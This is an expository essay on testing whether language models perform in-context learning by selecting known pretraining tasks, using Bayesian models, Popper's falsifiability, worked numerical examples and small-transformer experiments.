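# Testing whether a language model selects a known task from its context: which results would count against the claim

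## What it means to say a model selects a task from its context

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusted to improve those predictions. In-context learning is when material in the prompt makes the model better at a task without changing its weights. The prompt usually contains a few worked examples, although *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term for a broader range of abilities. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists in-context learning among the field's open problems and calls it poorly understood.

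Here is a small prompt for sorting restaurant reviews:

> The soup was cold and the service was slow. → Negative
>
> A wonderful evening from start to finish. → Positive
>
> The soup was wonderful and the service was quick. →

The first two lines are demonstrations, each a worked input-output example. The last line is the query, the input the model has to answer. A capable model will continue with "Positive".

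It is odd that this works, because two reviews cannot teach anyone what a favourable opinion is. One interpretation is that the model was trained on many examples of sentiment labelling during pretraining, its first long training on a large body of text, and the demonstrations only indicate that this is the task wanted now. Task selection, also called model selection or concept selection, is the claim that the prompt only identifies one of the training tasks, which are the tasks that occurred in the pretraining data.

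### Averaging over hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They assume that the process generating each training document first draws a hidden concept, then draws the words one at a time in a way typical of that concept. Their example is the short encyclopedia biography, which tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. Formally, each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that steps between unobserved states and emits a word from each.

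Nobody labels the concepts for the model. But a model that has picked up from the first sentences that it is in a biography will predict the next sentence better, so training rewards inferring the concept. Xie and colleagues then assume that the trained model matches the distribution of its training text exactly. Given that, its response to a prompt is an average:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

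The first factor is the prediction a single concept would give. The second is that concept's posterior, which is its probability once the model has read the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior (its probability before the prompt) times the probability that the concept would generate this prompt.

If the posterior concentrates on one concept as demonstrations accumulate, the other terms in the average become negligible, and the output is what that concept alone would give. "Selection" means only this concentration, and Xie and colleagues put "selecting" in quotation marks. The network need not contain a list of tasks with a pointer to one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the process as amortised inference, in which pretraining learns a computationally demanding inference rule once and the model reuses it at test time without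 explicitly running Bayes' rule.

Xie and colleagues use a prompt with the demonstrations "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the query "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text holds only two kinds of biographical sentence. In the first kind, a nationality follows the name 80 per cent of the time and an occupation 20 per cent. In the second kind, the proportions are reversed. The second kind is much more common, so it has a prior of 0.9 and the first has a prior of 0.1. The particular names and countries are equally likely under both, so each demonstration that gives a nationality is four times as likely under the first kind (0.8 against 0.2).

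The odds for the first kind start at 1 to 9. Each demonstration multiplies them by four, so they become 4 to 9 after one, 16 to 9 after two and 64 to 9 after three. The corresponding probabilities are 4/13, 16/25 and 64/73.

| Demonstrations | Posterior of the first kind | Chance that a nationality comes next, averaging over both kinds | The same chance, using only the more probable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
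| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The third column applies the formula. After two demonstrations, for example, it gives 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.58. With more demonstrations the value rises towards 0.80, which is what the first kind of sentence would give by itself. The repeated factor of four also assumes that, given the kind of sentence, one demonstration carries no information about the next.

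The last column corresponds to a stricter usage. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, reserve "model selection" for a predictor that uses only the most probable hypothesis, and they contrast it with model averaging. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that repeated a pattern and asked whether a random process had produced them. As the sequences grew longer, the model's answer changed abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random", which they interpreted as evidence of selection rather than averaging. That inference seems premature, because averaging can also produce abrupt changes if each piece of evidence is strong. For example, with a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood ratio of 100 per demonstration, the posterior rises from 0.09 after one demonstration to 0.91 after two. In what follows, "task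 selection" has the wider sense of a posterior that ends up concentrated on one training task, however it gets there.

Real prompts are less tidy than the biography example. In ordinary text "German" rarely comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi", so a string of demonstrations is improbable under every concept, including the right one. Most of Xie and colleagues' proof deals with this mismatch. They compare each wrong concept with the right one using the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration, *r*. After *n* demonstrations, the wrong concept's relative weight has changed by a factor of exp(*nr*), which approaches zero if *r* converges to a negative value. In the biography example, *r* is −log 4, so the weight falls to a quarter with each demonstration. The unnatural joins between demonstrations add error to *r*. The theorem therefore requires a condition called distinguishability, which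 means that the information inside a demonstration that separates the right concept from any other must exceed the error from the joins. When this condition holds, the model's top answer converges on the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs themselves carry information about the concept, in addition to the pairing of input with output.

If two concepts are too alike to satisfy the condition, the posterior may never settle on either. But concepts that close together also give nearly the same outputs, and Xie and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to one over the length of a demonstration. A model can therefore answer correctly while its posterior stays spread over several similar concepts, so a run of correct answers is not enough to show that it has selected one.

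Zero priors matter more for testing, because a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the prompt contains. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task at a rate that depends on the pretraining distribution, but the theorem covers only tasks with a positive prior. As *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out, the posterior cannot directly select a task that had zero probability in pretraining, though a system might still reach it by chaining together pieces it knows. Here, compositional task selection means the weaker claim that the prompt identifies a combination of training tasks, which may itself be new.

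### Three other ways to get "Positive" or "Negative"

The restaurant prompt does not show that task selection is what happened. At least three other processes could have produced an answer to it.

The model may have seen the third review, or a near copy, in its training data with the label attached, which is answer memorisation. The demonstrations would then contribute at most the output format, and the model would still give the same answer if someone replaced them with two different reviews, or deleted them and asked for a label. Memorisation would not provide an answer for a review written after the model was trained.

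Prompt copying is a cruder process in which the model finds the demonstration most similar to the query and repeats its output, or continues a string that has already appeared in the prompt. The query about the wonderful soup shares most of its words with the complaint about the cold soup, so copying by word overlap gives "Negative", while task selection gives "Positive". A conflict item is a test item on which two explanations predict different answers. This one separates copying from selection, but most sentiment prompts would not, because similar reviews in them have similar labels.

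Learning a new task in context would mean acquiring from the demonstrations an input-output rule that is neither a training task nor a combination of training tasks. Sentiment labelling is a poor test of this because every large model has already encountered it, but the same prompt can illustrate the problem facing a learner unfamiliar with sentiment. Two demonstrations fit the rule "favourable reviews are positive", but they fit "reviews that mention soup are negative" just as well, and the second rule gives the wrong answer to the query. Such a learner would need many more demonstrations to rule out alternatives like this, but it could also learn an arbitrary pairing of inputs with labels that no training text contained. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take sound as input, makes much the same distinction between task recognition and task learning. It repeats an earlier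 finding that recognition levels off after a few demonstrations, while learning improves steadily as demonstrations are added and emerges with model scale.

Selection, memorisation and successful learning would all produce the answer "Positive" for the restaurant query, so the correct answer rules out only copying by word overlap. More than one explanation can also be true of the same model, which could recall the answer to one prompt, copy the answer to another and select a task for a third.

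### Stored answers and stored tasks

The term "memorisation" causes much confusion in this debate because authors use it for two things with opposite implications for task selection.

The first is storing answers, the rival explanation above. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to generate coin flips, it might have been reproducing sequences from its training data. They counted the distinct sub-sequences in its output and found thousands, which makes wholesale reproduction unlikely. But GPT-3.5 also repeated certain long sub-sequences more often than their simple statistical model of its output predicted. They concluded that it was using a mixture of generation and memorisation, but cautioned that only further experiments could rule out memorisation of the sub-sequences altogether.

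The second is storing tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies kernel regression, a classical statistical method far simpler than a language model, on prompts that each contain examples of a linear rule. In the plotted case, training uses only 16 rules. As the training sample grows, the method first learns the average of these rules, then something close to a general solution that also works for unseen rules. Finally, it "memorizes" the training rules and treats any new prompt as an instance of one of the 16. This is the optimal policy for its training objective.

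That last phase is almost entirely task selection, and it doesn't require stored answers, because the model can apply rules learned in training to entirely new inputs. So evidence that a model has memorised its training tasks supports the selection account, while evidence that it has memorised the test items undermines any experiment meant to support that account. The
 claim that "the model is just memorising" could refer to either kind of memorisation.

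### When a result counts against the claim

The claim that a model selects a task from its context can be tested only if some result would contradict it. Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, made this the mark of a scientific theory. A good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better. Popper recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. It bothered Popper that any other case would have fitted the theory equally well. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the sun by an amount astronomers could check on eclipse photographs, and a clear absence of the effect would have refuted it. In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific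 Discovery*, Popper defined a theory as falsifiable if it is inconsistent with some statements of possible observations, which he called potential falsifiers.

The claim that a model selects a task can easily become like Adler's theory, compatible with any result. The concepts are hidden by definition, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks in a web-sized training corpus, so whatever a model does, someone can propose a concept under which it was the natural continuation. The claim becomes falsifiable once its defender limits the set of concepts, because it then implies that the model can't learn a rule outside that set from demonstrations. Defenders can state this limit in several ways, some much stricter than others.

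Even when a claim clearly rules out certain results, testing it involves a difficulty that the physicist Pierre Duhem described in his own field in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. An experimenter can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by combining it with auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the experimenter learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

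If a model correctly applies a rule that the experimenters believe they invented, they can count this against task selection only by assuming that the rule was absent from the training data and that copying from the prompt could not have produced the answers. A defender can reject either assumption and keep the hypothesis. A defender can also dispute what a failure shows, even on a task that everyone agrees was in the training data, by arguing that the model never fitted its training distribution exactly, that the line breaks between demonstrations caused the errors, or that the task was too similar to another one. None of these objections is frivolous, because each corresponds to an assumption or condition in Xie and colleagues' theorem.

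Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's irregular orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

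Popper's rule for such cases was to accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. "The rule must have been in the training data after all" meets that standard if the defender adds that a search of the corpus will find the rule, or that a model trained without those documents will lose the ability. Without such an addition, the assumption only restores agreement with the result. Popper also wanted a reproducible effect before anyone declared a theory falsified, so a handful of surprising completions would not be enough. And he asked for the criteria of refutation to be set beforehand, in a passage quoted in the same encyclopedia's entry *Karl Popper*. For an experiment on task selection, this means writing down before running the model how to decide whether a task was in its training data, and what to conclude if the model succeeds at one that was not.

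## Writing the hypothesis so that a result can contradict it

If the set of tasks is unrestricted, the task-selection hypothesis is true of every program that assigns probabilities to text. Everything a program does, over all possible prompts, can be defined as a single task with a prior of 1. The task's posterior is then 1 for any prompt, so the average over tasks has only one term and the program's output exactly matches that of the "selected" task. This holds even for a program that recites stored answers or copies from the prompt, so no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

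A single task that covers all behaviour is obviously a cheat. But a well-known theorem gets to nearly the same place by respectable means.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter θ from a prior π, then drawn every item independently from the distribution that θ fixes:

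$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Suppose a small program predicts coin flips. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The sequence heads, heads, tails then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so do the other two orders of two heads and a tail. Order doesn't affect the probability of longer sequences either, so the theorem applies. Here θ is the coin's probability of heads, all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 is again 1/12. The program only counts and stores no set of coins, but it can correctly be described as inferring which of infinitely many coins produced the flips.

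Even the concentration of the posterior is automatic, because if the program generates flips from its own predictions, the share of heads approaches some limit and the posterior concentrates on the coin with that bias. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses this limit to define the hidden parameter. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) follow de Finetti in treating uncertainty about θ as uncertainty about data not yet observed. They call their own observation that exchangeable sequence models do Bayesian inference "tautological".

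The tautology is still useful for measuring a model's uncertainty. It can't support the claim of task selection, though, because the theorem does not connect θ to anything in the training data. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives a "task prior" from the theorem by assuming that the examples within a task are exchangeable. "Task" here is a name for θ, and it remains an open question whether θ ranges over the training tasks.

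Real language models satisfy the theorem's condition, exchangeability, only roughly. Ye and Namkoong note that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are not naturally invariant to order once they receive information about position. Nobody expects single words to be exchangeable either, so the items have to be whole documents or demonstrations. The theorem does not apply to a model that violates exchangeability, but the one-task construction still does, because it works for any predictor.

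The claim that a model selects a known task also becomes impossible to contradict if "do whatever the examples do" counts as a training task. Web text is full of passages that give a few examples and then continue in the same way, so even a model that learns a completely new rule from its context would count as having selected that task. A task therefore has to be a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, which the demonstrations can identify but not change.

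Defenders are more likely to add a task each time a model does something unexpected than to start with an unlimited set. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a similar choice that a learner faces. In one example, the learner's rule is that labels change from 0 to 1 at input 4, but input 15 has twice had the label 0. The learner can record 15 as an exception, or it can adopt a richer rule in which the labels change back to 0 near the top. These options give different predictions for input 16, which the learner has not yet seen. A list of exceptions can accommodate any number of surprises but grows with each one, while the richer rule stays the same length and predicts future surprises. A task added after a success is like an entry on the exception list, unless it meets Popper's rule for new auxiliary assumptions.

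Balduzzi (2014) proved in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* that the more a theory rules out, the closer its best predictions come to the fit it achieves in hindsight. A hypothesis that allows an unlimited set of tasks fits every past result but offers no such assurance about the next one.

### What to fix before the experiment

A result can contradict task selection only by violating one of its restrictions, the most important of which is **the set of tasks** the model can select from. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a pair of probability distributions, one over inputs and one over the outputs given an input. A training task is one whose demonstrations occur in the pretraining data. This definition is clear, but taken literally it makes labelling film reviews and labelling restaurant reviews different tasks, because the inputs differ.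 Task selection would then be false if a model that had seen only film reviews labelled in pretraining could also label restaurant reviews, and few defenders would accept that conclusion. The hypothesis therefore has to specify which changes of topic, format or label words make a new task.

**The prior** needs a value, or at least a bound, before the test. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models broadly followed Bayesian updating on biased coins, and they attributed the deviations mainly to badly calibrated priors. They may well be right, but a prior chosen after the results are known can be adjusted to fit many of them. In the biography example, each demonstration multiplied the odds by four, so a prior of 0.1 became a posterior of 0.88 after three demonstrations. If a model's answers implied a posterior of only 0.25, lowering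 the prior to about 0.005 would restore agreement. But if the experimenters had declared beforehand that the prior was at least 0.01, the posterior should have been at least 0.39, and the result would have contradicted them. If they have no grounds for a bound, they can fit the prior on prompts with three demonstrations and keep it fixed for longer prompts. With a fitted prior of about 0.005, they would have to predict posteriors of about 0.57 after four demonstrations and 0.84 after five.

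Researchers also have to specify how demonstrations and instructions count as evidence for each task. Wrong labels should do little harm if the reviews and label words already reveal the task, but a lot if the evidence is in how reviews are paired with labels. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* counts an instruction such as "Classify ticket priority" as one piece of evidence however often the prompt repeats it, whereas wordings chosen independently for each demonstration all add evidence. An instruction that never accompanied the intended task in pretraining has zero probability under that task, even if its words are common. This could happen with an instruction that uses "revert" in the Indian English sense of "reply". Taken literally, Bayes' rule would then exclude the right task however many demonstrations followed, so the theory needs a further assumption about how the trained model handles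 such wording.

**Order and context source** can be evidence or noise. The context source is the task, dataset or author that the prompt's material comes from, and whether that material consists of instructions or demonstrations. A defender may hold that order is irrelevant, or that later demonstrations say more about what comes next. Either is a legitimate hypothesis, but if the defender switches between them to fit the results, the results can't contradict the claim. Gupta and colleagues found that the coin flips in the prompt outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias, so the hypothesis should also state the relative weight of instructions and demonstrations.

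The hypothesis should also state **the range of models and prompts** it covers. The research note *A Research Question* describes implicit Bayesian inference as making predictions very close to exact Bayesian ones on data consistent with the pretraining mixture. It leaves open what a model should do with other prompts, for which *Transcending Bayesian Inference* points out that inference over the training components is no longer optimal. A hypothesis restricted to familiar prompts is safe, but it doesn't cover new tasks, where selection and learning predict different results. Its range therefore has to include some prompts from outside the training mixture. The models need specifying too, since Li, Hou and colleagues tested only the LLaMA2 family and warned that their results might not hold for larger models.

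### Five claims under one name

The claim that a model selects a task can mean any of five things, and a result can refute one of them without counting against another.

The strictest hypothesis, **exact Bayesian prediction**, is that the model's probabilities equal those that Bayes' rule gives for the stated tasks, prior and evidence. One prompt on which they differ by more than rounding error refutes it. Sometimes the experimenter can refute it without the list of tasks. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that when the examples are independent draws from one source, a predictor corresponds to a Bayesian model of such draws if and only if it is exchangeable. In that case, the hypothesis is false if two orderings of the same demonstrations give different probabilities. Their own experiments test a related consequence, that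 a model's average prediction should not change after it has generated extra examples for itself. It would be surprising if any large language model passed, and Falck and colleagues accept that a transformer can satisfy such conditions only approximately.

**Prediction close to a Bayesian reference** is more realistic, but it requires a specified reference and a margin for how far the model may deviate from it. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) specifies the whole training prior and compares the losses of a transformer and a Bayesian predictor on the same opening stretches of sequences. At minimum, refuting the claim requires a gap wider than the margin that recurs on fresh prompts. The margin has to allow for small errors that accumulate. Falck and colleagues note that if the probability of going wrong at each step is *p*, the probability of going wrong at least once in *m* steps is 1 −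 (1 − *p*)^*m*. With a 1 per cent error rate, that is 63 per cent over 100 steps.

A model's closeness to a Bayesian predictor is poor evidence that it selects a known task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses two Bayesian predictors to describe how trained models behave. The prior of the first covers only the training tasks, and the prior of the second covers the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from. A model that matches the second predictor is Bayesian but can still handle tasks it wasn't trained on.

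Under **selection among training tasks only**, the model can use demonstrations only to choose among tasks it learned in training. Such a model can still beat random guessing on a new task that overlaps with a training task, although Li, Hou and colleagues derive from the hypothesis that its performance should resemble guessing. If a new rule agrees with ordinary sentiment labelling on 70 per cent of the reviews, for example, a model that selects sentiment labelling will score 70 per cent without having learned the new rule. To refute the hypothesis, the model must at least score reliably higher on one new task than the best single training task would, once the experimenter has ruled out copying and memorised answers. With few demonstrations, even that may not be enough, because averaging over several partly correct training tasks can produce a higher score than any one of them.

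**Selection among combinations of training tasks** survives many results that would refute the stricter claim. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, direct their criticism at the stricter kind of account, and their evidence comes from compositional tasks. Formally, Li, Hou and colleagues combine two tasks by feeding the output of one into the other:

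$$p_{\text{combined}}(\text{output}\mid\text{input})=\sum_{\text{intermediate}}p_{2}(\text{output}\mid\text{intermediate})\;p_{1}(\text{intermediate}\mid\text{input})$$

Labelling a review and then replacing the label with its antonym is one such combination. They put no limit on the length of the chain, so again almost no result could contradict the claim. They got from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or" by repeatedly replacing a word with a synonym.

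Limiting the number of pieces and the length of the chain lets the hypothesis rule out some results again, and counting shows how many. A vocabulary of 10,000 words offers about 100 million ways to rename two labels. With 1,000 pieces and chains of at most two, the 1,001,000 possible combinations cover at most about 1 per cent of these renamings. If a model masters five renamings drawn at random, the probability that the combinations cover all five is at most about one in ten billion. With 10,000 pieces, though, there are more than 100 million combinations, which could cover every renaming. A task with four labels would avoid this problem because it has about 10¹⁶ renamings. The minimum result that would refute the hypothesis is success on rules that a count or a proof shows to be outside the permitted combinations, again without copying or memorised answers.

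**Whether the model chooses one task or averages over several** is a separate question, and either answer is compatible with the claims about sets of tasks. In the biography example, a model that chooses in the strict sense of Bigelow and colleagues gives a nationality a probability of either 0.20 or 0.80. After two demonstrations, a reproducible 0.58 would refute choice, and a reproducible 0.80 would refute averaging. The experimenter has to examine each prompt's probabilities separately, because averaging across prompts can make sudden switches at different points look like gradual change.

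### What each explanation predicts

The table applies selection among training tasks, and its three rivals, to the restaurant reviews. It assumes that sentiment labelling is a training task, that the prompt contains many demonstrations, and that copying is based on word overlap.

To shuffle the labels, the experimenter randomly reassigns them among the demonstrations. For novel labels, two arbitrary words replace "Positive" and "Negative" throughout. In the conflict items, the demonstration most similar to the query has a label that is wrong for the query. Unpublished test items are reviews written after the model's training ended. For context from another task, the demonstrations label reviews by whether they discuss food or service.

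| Test | Task selection | Answer memorisation | Prompt copying | Learning a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark items | Correct | Correct if the items were in the training data | Correct where the most similar demonstration has the right label | Correct |
| Shuffled labels | Correct if reviews and label words suffice to identify the task; otherwise **no prediction** | Correct | Chance | Chance |
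| Novel labels | No better than the best training task | The old label; **no prediction** if the model must choose between the new words | Correct where the most similar demonstration has the right label | Improves with more demonstrations |
| Conflict items | Correct | Correct if stored; **no prediction** for a new review | Wrong | Correct |
| Unpublished test items | As good as on published items | Chance | As good as on published items | As good as on published items |
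| Context from another task | "Food" or "Service", correctly | The stored sentiment label | "Food" or "Service", from the most similar demonstration | "Food" or "Service", correctly |
| Reordered demonstrations | No change if order is not evidence; otherwise **no prediction** | No change | No change | **No prediction** without a stated learning procedure |

The top row is the usual benchmark result, and correct answers there are consistent with all four explanations. More benchmark items of the same kind would make the accuracy estimate more precise but wouldn't favour one explanation over another.

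Some tests are more informative when combined. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the labels and uses unpublished reviews as queries. If the defender of task selection has said that reviews and label words are enough to identify the task, only task selection predicts correct answers. Without that commitment, a failure would not count against the hypothesis.

### Rewriting a vague claim

"The model infers the task from the examples" is compatible with every column except memorisation, and a generous reader could fit that in too. Replacing the verb helps:

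> The examples determine only which training task the model carries out.

This excludes learning a new task, but it does not settle what counts as a "training task". If the model's training corpus is available, the experimenters can search it and make a list, T, of every fixed rule they find for labelling reviews, treating a change of label words as a new rule. To estimate how often the search misses a rule, they can hide invented rules in a copy of the corpus and count how many the search finds.

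> The examples determine only which rule on T the model carries out.

When this should happen depends on the prior and the evidence. Suppose the experimenters assume that ordinary sentiment labelling has a prior of at least 0.01, and that each demonstration of it at least doubles its odds against every other rule on T. Eleven demonstrations then raise the odds from 1:99 to at least about 21:1, a posterior of about 0.95, so prompts with 16 to 32 demonstrations contain more than enough to reach that level. The experimenters also declare that neither the order of the demonstrations nor the website they come from is evidence about the task.

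They still need a result that the claim rules out. They draw two words at random, say "lamp" and "river", and check that no rule on T uses either as a label. Half the prompts use "lamp" for favourable reviews and the other half use "river", so a preference for one word cannot raise the score. The queries are unpublished conflict items. Strictly, Bayes' rule has no answer here, because every rule on T gives these demonstrations zero probability, and a defender could later say that the hypothesis predicted nothing. The final wording closes that exit:

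> In this model, 16 to 32 demonstrations determine only which rule on T the model applies, regardless of their order or the website they come from. When the demonstrations use two new label words, the model will choose the right word for a new review at most half the time, which is the best any rule on T can do. When the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", it will label the same reviews correctly.

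The hypothesis can now fail in two ways. If the model does badly with the familiar words, either the assumptions about the prior and the evidence are doubtful, or the model never learned sentiment labelling well enough to be a test case. If it reliably picks the right new word more than half the time, by a margin set in advance, the result contradicts selection among training tasks. Copying the most similar demonstration could not explain this result, since on conflict items it always gives the wrong word. Selection among combinations would still be possible, because the model might label the sentiment and then rename the label. To test that version too, the experimenters would have to limit the pieces and the length of the chain, and repeat the experiment with several more pairs of words.

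## Trying the test on small models whose training tasks are known

The experiment with "lamp" and "river" requires a complete list, T, of the rules in the training data, and nobody can be sure that T is complete for a web-sized corpus. Experimenters can remove this doubt by generating the training data themselves and training a small transformer on it from scratch. T then contains exactly the rules they put in, and a task they draw at random afterwards is new.

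Researchers who know the training tasks can also check the test itself. They can write one short program that only selects among those tasks and another that doesn't use them, then run the test on both programs as if they were trained models. The correct result for each is known in advance. If the test doesn't distinguish the two, there is little point in running it on a transformer.

### Two predictors for an urn of coloured balls

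These programs are the two Bayesian predictors that Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call memorizing and generalizing in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The **seen-tasks predictor** has a prior over only the training tasks, and the **general predictor** has a prior over the whole family of tasks they came from.

In the simplest setting, each task is an urn that holds balls of *m* colours in fixed proportions. The prompt is a series of draws from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and the model has to predict the next colour. The experimenters create *D* urns at random, with every mix of colours equally likely, and train the model only on draws from those urns.

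Let *w*<sub>*d,k*</sub> be the share of colour *k* in urn *d*, and let *n*<sub>*k*</sub> be the number of balls of that colour among the *n* balls drawn so far. The seen-tasks predictor gives colour *k* the probability

$$p_{\text{seen}}(k)=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{d,k}\prod_{j=1}^{m} w_{d,j}^{\,n_j}}{\sum_{d=1}^{D}\prod_{j=1}^{m} w_{d,j}^{\,n_j}}$$

The product is the probability that urn *d* would have produced the draws so far, so the urns that explain the prompt best have the most weight in the average. The general predictor needs no list of urns:

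$$p_{\text{general}}(k)=\frac{n_k+1}{n+m}$$

With two colours, this is the coin-flipping program from the discussion of de Finetti's theorem. (The paper's appendix prints the sequence length alone as the denominator, which makes the probabilities add up to more than 1.)

Suppose there are three colours and only two training urns. Urn A is 60 per cent red, 30 per cent green and 10 per cent blue, and urn B is 10 per cent red, 30 per cent green and 60 per cent blue. The first two prompts below look like draws from urn A, and the last two look like draws from a new urn that is mostly green.

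| Balls in the prompt | Next colour | Seen-tasks predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 red, 3 green, 1 blue | Red | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 60 red, 30 green, 10 blue | Red | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1 red, 8 green, 1 blue | Green | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 10 red, 80 green, 10 blue | Green | 0.30 | 0.79 |

On the familiar urn, the seen-tasks predictor reaches the right answer sooner, but the general predictor soon catches up and the two become hard to distinguish. On the new urn, their predictions never agree. Both training urns are 30 per cent green, so the seen-tasks predictor can't give green a probability above 0.30, however much green is in the prompt. A test of task selection therefore needs prompts from new tasks.

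### Measuring which predictor the model resembles

A transformer will rarely match either predictor exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues measure where it lies between them. Let *h* stand for the model's predictions, *G* for the general predictor's and *S* for the seen-tasks predictor's, and let *d* be a distance between two sets of predictions. The relative distance is

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{r+1}{2},\qquad r=\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,S)}{d(G,S)}$$

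The relative distance is 0 when the model matches the general predictor and 1 when it matches the seen-tasks predictor. Suppose the model is 0.05 from the general predictor and 0.35 from the seen-tasks predictor, and the two predictors are 0.40 apart. Then *r* is (0.05 − 0.35)/0.40 = −0.75 and the relative distance is (*r* + 1)/2 = 0.125, so the model is close to the general predictor.

This number can mislead. Distances of 0.50 and 0.80 would also give 0.125, although a model that far from both predictors resembles neither. The value can even fall outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case Wurgaft and colleagues move it to the nearer end, so it looks like a perfect match. They saw this occasionally, for example early in training, when a regression model may give the same answer to every input. To avoid this, they apply their theory to a model only once some blend of the two predictors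 describes it nearly as well as a blend ever will. They also plot the absolute distances, and anyone who uses the measure should do the same.

Another problem arises when there are many training tasks. The two predictors then give similar answers, so *d*(*G*, *S*) approaches zero and small errors in the other distances cause large changes in the ratio.

### From five tasks to thousands

Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million words and symbols in total, from five hidden concepts and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose as they added demonstrations and made each one longer, as their theory predicts. They then removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. A four-layer transformer trained on one concept didn't improve with more demonstrations, as selection implies, because it had no other concepts to choose from. Training on random data that contained every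 possible transition between words didn't help either. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

Selection among training tasks predicts that last result, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. The four-layer transformer was the weakest model tested. With a vocabulary of 50, it reached only about 60 per cent accuracy on prompts from its own training concepts, compared with 85 per cent for a 16-layer transformer and 96 per cent for an LSTM, an older kind of network. Its accuracy also differed by 10 to 40 per cent between orderings of the same four demonstrations, so anyone repeating the experiment should use many orderings. The more serious limitation is that five concepts may be too few for a model to learn anything more general.

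Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks directly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. A demonstration pairs a random input **x**, also eight numbers, with the output *y* = **w**·**x** plus some noise of variance σ². The model sees up to 16 inputs and predicts the output for each from the pairs before it. Here the seen-tasks predictor averages the training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the demonstrations:

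$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{seen}}=\frac{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf w_i}{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of the squared errors that vector *i* makes on the demonstrations. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the demonstrations while keeping the estimated numbers small:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{general}}=(\mathbf X^{\top}\mathbf X+\sigma^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf X^{\top}\mathbf y$$

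The rows of **X** are the inputs in the prompt, and **y** lists their outputs.

A version with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, the new task's slope is 5, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments. After a single demonstration with *x* = 1 and *y* = 5, the seen-tasks predictor settles on 3, the nearer of its two slopes, and stays there. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after one such demonstration and 20/4.25, or about 4.7, after four.

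With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the seen-tasks predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its errors no longer closely matched that predictor's. It did much better on new tasks, but slightly worse than it could have on the training objective.

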